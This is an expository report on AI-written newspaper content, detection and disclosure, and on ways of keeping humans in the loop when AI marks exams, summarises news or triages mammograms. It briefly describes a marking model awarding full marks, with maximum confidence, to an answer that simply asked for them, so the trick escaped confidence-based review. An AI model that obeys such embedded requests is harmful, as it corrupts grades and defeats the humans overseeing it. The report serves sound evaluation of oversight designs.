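Researchers see only the finished newspaper article, so they have to infer from the text how it was written. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%.

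Very few of the flagged articles can be false positives. Pangram's maker, which employs some of the researchers, puts the false-positive rate on news at 0.001%, and an outside test found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be mistakes. But the older articles came from three national papers, and the rate could be different for local weather reports. A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" labels in a sample but only 78% of its "AI" labels, perhaps because the two classify mixed text differently.

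Missed AI text matters as well. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share of AI text can be worked out from the share it flags:

true share = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Assuming a detection rate of 90%, a flagged share of 9.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% imply a true share of about 10%. This estimate excludes AI use that didn't affect the wording. For example, if a model picked the three facts in the library summary and the editor wrote the sentences, the detector would have no AI-written text to find.

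Most of the AI text was in small papers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Guest writers, such as politicians and chief executives, wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, and regular columnists wrote almost none.

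Russell and colleagues checked one flagged article from each of 200 newspapers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the papers, and two others banned AI outright. Because each newspaper counted once, a chain that labels hundreds of automated weather reports has little effect on the disclosure count. The count therefore reflects newspapers' habits better than the share of AI articles that carry a label.

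A publication that doesn't disclose AI use isn't always hiding it. An editor may not know that a senator's office drafted an opinion piece with a chatbot. In one article that Pangram classified as human-written, a quotation seemed to be AI-generated, and the reporter had probably received it that way from the person quoted.

The researchers also checked facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. They found at least one invented claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. AI may not account for the whole gap. A newspaper with two staff is more likely to use a chatbot and less likely to have someone to check facts, so some of its articles would have contained errors even without AI.

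A more recent study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate uses a more elaborate version of the correction above, in which the detectors' error rates vary with language, type of site and text length. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most connected, a difference similar to that between local and national papers. The 24% can't be compared with the 9.1% for newspapers because the pages include shops and personal sites.

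*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) reports that AI had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of sampled articles from several Turkish news outlets. That figure is hard to rely on, because a detector that wrongly flagged two or three in every hundred human-written articles would produce it even if no journalist had used AI.

### Why so little of it carries a label

Russell and colleagues cite Pew surveys in which 76% of Americans thought it important to know whether AI had produced a text, but 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew an AI had written it.

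Experiments with real labels have had similar results. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, and labelled some at random as AI-generated. The label made people less likely to believe a headline or want to share it, whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant a machine had done everything without supervision. Most readers would therefore misunderstand the label if a newspaper put it on an article that a reporter wrote and a chatbot tidied up.

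Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon tested American readers' reactions to articles that AI had actually written. Readers trusted a news organisation less when its article carried an AI label, even though they rated the article as no less accurate or fair. The drop was concentrated among people who trusted the news more to begin with. It mostly disappeared when the article also listed the sources the AI had used, though such a list helps readers only if the article reports those sources correctly.

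An AI label may reduce readers' trust in a newspaper without making them more careful. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy question and told some that an AI expert had written it and others that a human expert had. The messages shifted people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. Most participants believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them or how accurate they thought it was.

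These results give editors a motive not to disclose AI use, because a newspaper loses some trust as soon as it labels its AI articles but loses it for unlabelled ones only if someone finds out. However, nobody in these experiments asked editors for their reasons, and the audit suggests more ordinary ones, such as having no policy or not knowing what a contributor did. The experiments also measured reactions to only one or a few items in a survey. Readers might soon stop noticing a label that appeared on every weather report.

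The chance of being found out using AI is rising. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the AI detector Pangram. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. The detector flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people and caught 97% of those written entirely by AI. The best general chatbots did about as well when the researchers asked them who had written a text, so a suspicious reader no longer needs a special tool. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* that people have credited the detector with exposing AI use at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

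### How errors got past the people who could have caught them

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list, kept for the trade publication Press Gazette, of cases where AI in the news has gone wrong. It helps show how errors happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many articles involved AI and had no errors, or had errors that nobody noticed. Well-known publications also attract more scrutiny than the local papers where the audit found most AI text. The list favours errors that someone can prove, such as an invented quotation, so it would probably not include a summary that left out the petition against the library closures.

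The best documented case of people reviewing a text and still missing its errors is Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is real. It was published in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) writes that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language. He says the manuscript then went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders challenged his citations.

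Their review removed links that led nowhere, false reference numbers and quotations with no source. The errors it missed were the ones that read well, including a remark that the journalist Kara Swisher had never made. Five days after publication, a *New York Times* reporter asked Rosenbaum where one quotation came from, which led to the rest of the story. The editors could have asked the same about every quotation, but checking each one against a recording or a printed source is a separate job from editing, and the 4,000 changes are not evidence that anyone did it.

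Rosenbaum says that AI also altered some quotations while he was editing. If so, even a careful check in the second round of editing would not have covered changes made in the fourth. This is his own account, and he has an interest in who or what is blamed, although he accepts responsibility for the errors. The acknowledgements disclosed his use of AI, but readers still had no way to tell which quotations were false.

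A false quotation can also begin as a fair summary. Tobitt reports that the *New York Times* published words attributed to the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, that he had not said and that came from an AI's summary of his views. An editor who followed Canadian politics closely might have been the least likely to find them odd, because they may well have matched what he thinks. Expertise could not replace checking the words against a transcript, which would have exposed the mistake.

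In other cases, each organisation relied on another to do the checking. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist, although most of the authors were real. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had produced the list with AI and told the news site 404 Media that he had not checked it. The syndicate King Features sold it as part of a ready-made supplement, which the newspaper printed without reviewing because it assumed the syndicate had done so. Looking up any of the ten titles would have taken a minute, but nobody was responsible for doing it.

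Newsrooms have also published work by writers who turned out not to exist. In 2025 *Wired* ran a feature by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry inside a video game. *Wired* later admitted that the piece had not been properly fact-checked or given a final edit by a senior editor. When the writer could not give ordinary payment details, an editor ran the text through two AI detectors, and both suggested that a person had written it. The magazine then investigated the people and events in the story and withdrew it. Tobitt describes a similar case at the *Mississippi Free Press*, where an invoice in a different name exposed the writer.

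Another editor, Jacob Furedi of the magazine *Dispatch*, stopped the same freelancer, Blanchard, before publication. Blanchard had pitched him a story about a former mining town in Colorado, and Furedi looked for the town and could not find it. Checking whether the story was true was more useful than using the detectors to check whether a machine had written it.

Newsroom review can also fail on small, routine tasks. *The Daily Beast* tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite safeguards, according to *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026).

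In the clearest case from education, a teacher who had no part in the official checks noticed scoring errors. In 2025 a program gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the Massachusetts state exams, NBC10 Boston reported. The program worked from sample essays that people had scored, and people gave a second reading to 10% of the essays it marked. A primary-school teacher in Lowell was reading her pupils' essays over the summer, looked up their scores and found that some made no sense. She told her principal, who told the district. An official there found an essay scored zero that she thought deserved six points out of seven.

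If the second readings covered a random tenth of the essays, humans read about 140 of the faulty ones. Those readers may have given different scores without anyone noticing a pattern, since markers often disagree and the faulty essays were spread over many schools. Or the fault may have arisen outside the sample. The state described the fault only as a temporary technical issue.

Unlike the official readers, the Lowell teacher knew what these children could write, and she was looking at one class instead of a stream of essays by strangers. She also had a way to report her doubts, because Massachusetts sends schools provisional results and gives them time to raise problems before the scores become final. After the district complained, the contractor rescored essays from 145 districts, most of which had probably not noticed anything wrong.

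## Ways of keeping a human in the loop, and how they performed

Five rounds of editing did not remove the false quotations from *The Future of Truth*, and a human second reading of one essay in ten did not reveal the faulty Massachusetts scores. How much a human in the loop helps depends largely on which outputs that person sees, whether they form their own view first, and what they check the output against. Schools, newsrooms and hospitals have made these choices differently, with very different costs and results.

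### A person checks everything

In the simplest arrangement, a person reads every output before it takes effect. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG, Norway's largest newspaper, does this for roughly 200 new articles a day. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each article, and a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

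Trattner, who directs a media research centre at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations how long the human check takes, and none had measured it. The best estimate came from *Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily where AI writes a short version of each finished story. The paper's development editor thinks that the story's reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, and that an editor then needs another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes.

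The paper's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories a day. If checking a story takes one minute and writing it takes four, they save a combined 45 to 60 minutes a day, as long as the editor would have read a human-written version anyway. If the editor's check is extra work, the slowest checks take four minutes in total and save almost no time.

The development editor guesses that one short version in ten needs a correction, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing. Trattner concludes that checking takes little effort for whoever did the original work. The reporter who covered the library closures would notice at once that a summary had left out the petition, whereas an editor new to the story would have to read the whole article and choose the facts again.

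*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election, reports that quiz makers found it slow to investigate facts in areas they didn't know and difficult to spot the AI's errors. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 office workers by the software company Workday, in which rework used up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. But neither source compares an author and an outsider on the same check, and the figures from *Bergens Tidende* are one editor's estimates. Trattner discloses that the newspaper and its owner help to fund his centre.

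*Fjell-Ljom*, a small paper in the mountain town of Røros, had more trouble. It has tried AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026, for tasks from summarising documents to drafting articles. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026), written by two of the paper's editors, reports that the models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, and stated conclusions more firmly than the sources allowed. Several times, a summary of meeting minutes contained quotations although the minutes had none. Their content wasn't exactly wrong, so an editor who knew the subject could easily have let them through. The paper reduced the problem by having the model check the quotations in its own answer.

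Vold writes that errors arose where the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided where a person must check. The editors now leave the final decision to a person on any task that needs journalistic judgement or where a mistake would do serious harm. They prefer fixed rules to a language model where rules can do the job. They also run the model on their own computer, so no supplier can change it without their knowledge. They haven't yet built a set of tests to repeat after each change, so they can't say how many errors still get through.

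Reviewers who check everything also get tired. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders and other experts, reports that the Indian news site Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted work its staff must review. They had been closely checking text that they would once have published comfortably. Simon, in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, sees a basic conflict between having a person examine every item and the speed and scale that publishers want from AI. VG eases this conflict by having a model reject weak suggestions first, though that model may share some blind spots with the one it checks.

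A reviewer who reads one item at a time can't see patterns across many items. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of pronouns in translated text. Nobody can tell from one article whether a system uses "he" too often, but counting the pronouns in 10,000 articles can show it.

### Checking every mark

The Vrije Universiteit Brussel tried the same arrangement in two undergraduate mathematics courses, and researchers measured how long it took. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes six short tests that students answered by hand. GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed grading key, and the system used the highest mark as the provisional one. A human grader then saw the answer, all five marks and the model's reasons, and accepted or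 overruled the provisional mark.

Taking the highest mark protects students from marks that are too low. It also means that if the model marks an answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 9 out of 10, the grader starts from the 9.

Six experienced graders worked about 23% faster with the AI than without it (95% confidence interval 1% to 41%), though the paper's introduction gives 16%. Either saving is useful, but someone had to write the grading keys first, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had to revise them repeatedly. An early key gave four points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, including those that didn't help solve the problem.

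The graders' marks agreed with the model's about as closely as two people marking by hand agreed with each other, and sometimes more closely. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the graders had seen the model's mark before choosing their own, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found signs that this had shifted their marks towards the model's. In about 3% of comparisons, the human and the model were much further apart than two human graders ever were, which suggests that graders rejected some serious mistakes. Nobody planted errors in the tests, so the number of mistakes graders accepted is unknown.

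### The AI suggests and the person writes

A school can also give the AI a smaller role by having it suggest comments while a person writes the feedback. FeedbackWriter works this way, highlighting sentences and offering ready-worded comments. Its designers left the final comment boxes and the score empty, so students receive no comments or score unless a teaching assistant enters them.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For the first of two essay assignments, half the students received comments from teaching assistants who used the AI tool, and half from teaching assistants who worked without it. The groups swapped for the second. All the teaching assistants had the same marking scheme and the same stock of comments from earlier courses,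 so the comparison isolates the effect of the AI's suggestions fairly well.

Students who received AI-assisted comments wrote revisions that were half a standard deviation better, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past about 19 others. The improvement was larger when assistants adopted more of the AI's critical suggestions. But the assistants chose which suggestions to adopt, so they may have adopted more for essays that were easier to improve.

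The two groups scored about the same on a test after the revision, with no statistically significant difference. The students had handed in better essays without showing that they understood more economics, much as the Turkish pupils solved more practice problems without doing better in the exam. A typical comment, on an essay that covered consumers but not producers, was "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" A student can respond by adding a sentence about producers and still not know how to work out who bears the burden of another tax.

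Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that the assistants agreed with about 88% of the AI's judgements on whether an essay met an item of the marking scheme, and corrected the other 12%. It presents the corrections as a sign that human oversight matters, which they may be, but the agreement rate can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the assistants missed.

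The trial also had no group of students who received the AI's comments directly, so it provides no evidence of how much the assistants improved those comments. It does provide good evidence that the tool helped the assistants.

This arrangement takes more human time than approving finished feedback, since an assistant still has to read each essay and write the comments. The course had selected its assistants competitively and trained them, and the instructors had refined the marking scheme over several rounds. A department with a vague scheme and rushed markers might get much less from the same tool. The most likely failure is that an assistant reads only the highlighted sentences. Before building the tool, the researchers watched experienced assistants and found that searching an essay for the relevant sentences was especially tiring, so assistants have good reason to let the AI do it. An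 assistant who does so may miss good arguments that the AI didn't highlight.

### Sending the doubtful answers to a teacher

Routing saves more time because most of the AI's outputs take effect without human review. *CHiLLER*, the Stockholm system for marking short answers, routes by confidence. It calculates a probability for every possible mark and uses the highest as its confidence. If that is below 50%, a teacher marks the answer.

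Routing by confidence works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the marks given with 80% confidence are right. A teacher therefore begins by marking a batch of answers from the same exam. The system uses most of them to adapt the model and the rest to adjust the model's confidence scores.

The researchers tested this on 180 answers from a master's course in data mining. They counted a mark as a large error if it differed from the teacher's by two or more, and the model made 12 such errors. At the 50% threshold, the system sent 29 answers (16.1%) to the teacher, including 9 of the 12 with large errors. A random selection of 29 answers would have included about two.

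| Teacher marks answers with confidence below | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Large errors among the accepted marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 19 | 8 | 4 of 161 |
| 50% | 29 | 9 | 3 of 151 |
| 60% | 53 | 11 | 1 of 127 |

Each further large error takes more marking to catch. Raising the threshold from 45% to 50% gives the teacher ten more answers to mark and catches one more large error. Raising it again to 60% adds another 24 answers and catches two more. The 75% capture rate is imprecise because it is based on 12 errors. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to about 90%.

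Smaller errors got through more often. At the 50% threshold, about 27 of the 151 accepted marks differed from the teacher's, 24 of them by one mark, which is a third of the credit on a three-mark question.

The test replayed an exam that a teacher had already marked, so an error counted as caught if it reached the teacher's pile. A teacher who saw the model's suggested mark might still accept some of these errors. However, routing should make review more worthwhile, because the model's mark was wrong for about two-thirds of the 29 answers in the pile. That is far above the error rate at which review becomes worthwhile in the simple model given earlier, and a teacher who finds mistakes that often has good reason to stay alert.

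The 16.1% figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the 796 teacher-marked answers that the researchers used to adapt and calibrate the system. With those and the 29 routed answers, the teacher's share was 825 of the exam's 976 answers, or 85%. Routing would save much more in an exam with several thousand answers, provided that about 800 marked answers were still enough to prepare the system. The computing costs almost nothing compared with the marking.

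### When the AI is sure and wrong

If the AI marks an answer wrongly but with high confidence, the teacher never sees it. A student may complain if the mark is too low but probably won't if it is too high, so the error may go unnoticed.

*CHiLLER* reports two forms of this problem. The system was overconfident on the new exam when it was calibrated on earlier years of the same course. A version of the model without enough adaptation also gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that simply asked for them. The threshold can't stop a student who discovers such a trick, because the trick raises both the mark and the confidence.

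A school could look for confident errors by having a teacher mark a random sample of the accepted answers. This is a sensible precaution but a weak one when errors are rare. With 3 large errors among 151 accepted answers, a random sample of 15 would contain at least one of them only about 27% of the time. Sampling is better at detecting a fault that affects many answers, such as a wrong answer key, than at finding an error that affects one student.

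### When AI markers disagree

Another way to find doubtful answers is to have several models mark each one and send those they disagree on most to a person. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this at Durham University with up to five models from different companies, in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They averaged the models' marks and measured how far each average was from the human mark.

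Disagreement was a good guide to marking error for 1,151 school and textbook questions, most of them worth one or two marks. The 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error. If a person marked those, the average error on the rest would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% for all the answers. Disagreement was a much weaker guide to error for longer university exam questions.

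Sending the AI models' widest disagreements to a person failed for work that markers judge as a whole. For scientific plots, which people and AI both marked fairly consistently, it was no better than choosing plots at random. For short physics essays, it was worse than random. Yeadon and colleagues explain that when a question has one right answer and two models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But if one model gives an essay 62 and another gives it 68, both marks may be reasonable.

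The essay result also reflects disagreement among the human markers. Five people with experience of the course marked each set of essays, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.05, which is almost no agreement (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). No method of routing can find the wrong marks when examiners don't agree on which marks are right. A department in this position would do better to work on its marking scheme before buying a program.

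Even on the questions where disagreement worked best, all five models were sometimes wrong together. They gave full marks to 13 answers that deserved none, and no marks to 9 that deserved full marks. In one case, every model accepted an answer for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that counted the weight of the water but left out the much greater pressure of the air above it. When the researchers supplied the correct solutions, wrong answers with unanimous full marks fell from 13 to 2. But right answers with unanimous zeros rose from 9 to 12, because the models became stricter about right answers that were worded or rounded differently from those solutions.

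Those figures come from answers that older AI models wrote, because the researchers had no suitable student answers. Real students make different kinds of mistakes, so the 59% may not hold in a classroom.

Repeated marks from a single model may be less informative. In the Brussels mathematics tests, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues hoped to flag answers automatically when GPT-5.1's five marks differed, but found no threshold that separated harmless variation from real mistakes, so they kept a person checking every mark.

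### Deciding how many radiologists look

The strongest evidence for any form of routing comes from breast screening. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive when almost all the women are healthy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI.

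In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The score therefore determined how much human attention each woman received, but a person still read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back.

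| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The later cancers are those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Counting them shows how many cancers the radiologists missed, though some will have been too small to see at the time. With AI, screening found 6.4 of about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly 80.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. That means about 1.1 readings for each woman instead of 2, so roughly one woman in ten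 must have had her scan read by a second radiologist.

This is among the strongest studies of human review, because it took place in a working screening programme and followed patients for long enough to find many of the missed cancers. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in later cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone. Radiologists in the AI group had help with both routing and detection, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

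In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial used one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests why these limits matter. In that study, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI support. With the AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms, so the AI had made them less willing to call women back. Fewer false alarms might be worth the additional missed cancers in ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, but the study shows that a radiologist reassured by an AI can miss a cancer she would have found alone.

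### Why essays and news are different

A school would find it hard to copy the Swedish result. A biopsy can confirm cancer, so developers can train a program on known outcomes and researchers can count its misses. They can check an essay mark only against examiners' opinions, and at Durham those barely agreed. A wrong mark also doesn't become apparent two years later, as a missed cancer often does.

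The errors are also distributed differently. More than 99% of the women had no cancer, so a program can safely recommend less attention for most of them. Small errors may affect almost every essay mark, so checking only a small group of high-risk essays would miss most of the errors.

Sweden also started with two radiologists for each woman, so it could drop one in most cases and still have a human reading. A school with a single marker that did the same would leave most essays without a human marker. A national exam board that already pays two examiners for each essay could copy the design more easily. It could keep one examiner for every essay and use the AI to decide which essays need a second, but it would first have to find a risk score that predicts errors in essay marks.

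The wider medical evidence also suggests that AI help is more useful for well-defined tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that it improved results when doctors were looking for something specific in an image. In the paper's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Marking a history essay or summarising a council meeting is more like open-ended diagnosis than like looking for a tumour.

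A newspaper could still route stories by how much harm a mistake would do, without trying to predict where the model will go wrong. For example, it could send every summary that names an accused person to a second editor. Under this rule, a second editor would have seen the summary about the accused librarian if the model's draft had named her. The rule would not have helped with the petition, because checking a summary for risky content doesn't reveal what was left out.

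### Making people decide before they see the answer

All these arrangements determine which outputs people see. Reviewers may also do better if they have to think before they accept an output, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. The most common method is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think*, published in 2021 by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. Some participants immediately saw an AI's suggestion with a simple explanation. Others had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait for it, or had to ask for it. These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with the simple explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance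 most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who don't. If a school chose its marking software by asking teachers which they liked, it would probably choose a program without such obstacles.

Committing to an answer first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and some had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower, but 19 people are too few to show that it never does. People don't always stick to their first answer, however. Analysts in the farming trial often gave up a stated preference when their agent disagreed.

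In one approach to breast screening, the AI can't influence the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This approach detected more cancers than conventional reading, but it saves less work than the Swedish trial's routing because two radiologists still read every mammogram.

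A teacher who decides first has to mark the essay herself, so the AI saves her no time and only adds a second mark. That may be worth having for a final exam but not for weekly homework. Deciding first takes an editor only a minute or two. Before opening the model's summary of the library story, she could skim the article and write down the three facts she would choose. If the petition is on her list but missing from the summary, she will notice. This is one of the few checks that can reveal an omission.

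### Showing the case for both sides

Another way to slow people down is to give them arguments for more than one answer. Chenglei Si and colleagues tried this in 2023 with 80 people checking whether claims were true. When a language model explained only its own verdict, people relied on it too much if the verdict was wrong. When it gave reasons for and against the claim, they relied on it less but did no better than people using a search engine. People given both arguments still have to find out which one fits the facts. Benk and Miller likewise found no overall gain from helping people weigh the evidence for several answers.

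An experiment with 628 people, reported by Buçinca and colleagues in 2025, had more promising results. Some explanations addressed the mistake a person was likely to make, while others only justified the AI's choice. People who saw the first kind became better at making such decisions without help, and were no less accurate when they used the AI. A marking tool might do this by telling a trainee, "You may want to give this a 7 for its vocabulary, but it never answers the question." Nobody in the experiment was a trainee teacher, so we don't know whether this would work for essay marking.

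### Planting errors on purpose

Reviewers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools among other objects in images that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports deal with this by adding images of fake weapons to real scans and telling screeners afterwards whether they caught them.

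The mammogram study in which half the women had cancer shows both sides of this effect. Radiologists had found 61% of the cancers in ordinary screening, while radiologists reading the same images in the study without AI found 81%. But the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 98% to 67%. The conditions differed in other ways too, since nobody in the study had to call a real woman back. Still, a reviewer who expects errors will probably find more of them and also "correct" more outputs that were right.

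A school could measure how well teachers review the program's suggested marks by planting a few wrong ones. Before students saw their marks, the school would have to remove any planted errors that teachers had accepted. If a teacher catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 40%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The school should also count how many correct marks she changes, or it may mistake general suspicion for skill. The planted errors must resemble the program's real ones, because a teacher who catches a 2 on an excellent essay may still miss a 66 that should be a 71.

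Most of these experiments used short tasks, and few participants were doing their own job. A more relevant test has been registered, but the registration includes no results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to have about 1,500 schoolteachers mark short pieces of work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested mark, or with a suggested mark and a brief reason. Some suggestions would be right and others wrong. Unlike the Greek experiment, this one would measure how often teachers reject correct suggestions as well as how often they accept wrong ones, and it would show how they mark without any suggestion.

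### The designs compared

The sizes of the effects in this table cannot be compared, because the studies measured different things and only some tested what reviewers actually did.

| Design | What a person reviews | Who reviews it | Cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything, *Bergens Tidende* | Every short version of a story | The reporter, then an editor | Up to about 4 minutes, against 3 to 5 to write one (estimates) | No measured error rate |
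| Check everything, Brussels mathematics tests | Every suggested mark | An experienced grader | 23% less time than marking by hand, plus the work on grading keys | Agreement with the AI similar to agreement between two people |
| AI suggests, person writes (FeedbackWriter) | Every essay and suggested comment | A trained teaching assistant | A full reading and a detailed marking scheme | Revisions better by half a standard deviation, no clear gain on a later test |
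| Route by confidence (*CHiLLER*) | 29 of 180 answers | The course teacher | About 800 answers marked in advance | 9 of 12 large errors reached the teacher |
| Route by disagreement, short physics questions | The 20% of answers with the widest disagreement | A human marker | Five AI marks for each answer | Those answers held 59% of the error; no gain for essays |
| Route by risk, Swedish breast screening | Every mammogram, and the riskiest ones twice | One or two radiologists | 44% less reading than with two radiologists | 80.5% of cancers found at screening, against 73.8% |
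| Decide first | Every case, before seeing the AI's answer | The person who decides | Often as much work as having no AI | Less overreliance, but also more rejection of good advice |
| Show both sides | Arguments for and against an answer | The person who decides | More to read | Less overreliance, but no better than a search engine |
| Plant errors | Real outputs mixed with known errors | The usual reviewer | Preparing the errors and removing them afterwards | More targets found when they are common, probably with more false alarms |

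## Rules that require a human, and what they achieve

Schools and newsrooms can often choose how to involve a human, but sometimes a law or professional rule requires one. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a machine makes alone, and its AI Act adds duties to oversee some AI systems and label some AI-written text. The AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties start on different dates, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of them in July 2026.

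| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on important decisions that a machine makes alone | Has applied since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | A label on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Has applied since 2 August 2026 |
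| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems that people can effectively oversee | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |

### When the machine decides alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. One homework mark is unlikely to be significant enough for the right to apply, but an exam mark that decides who goes to university probably is.

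Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a teacher approves thirty suggested exam marks in four minutes, Article 22 may therefore still apply to them, even though she signed each one.

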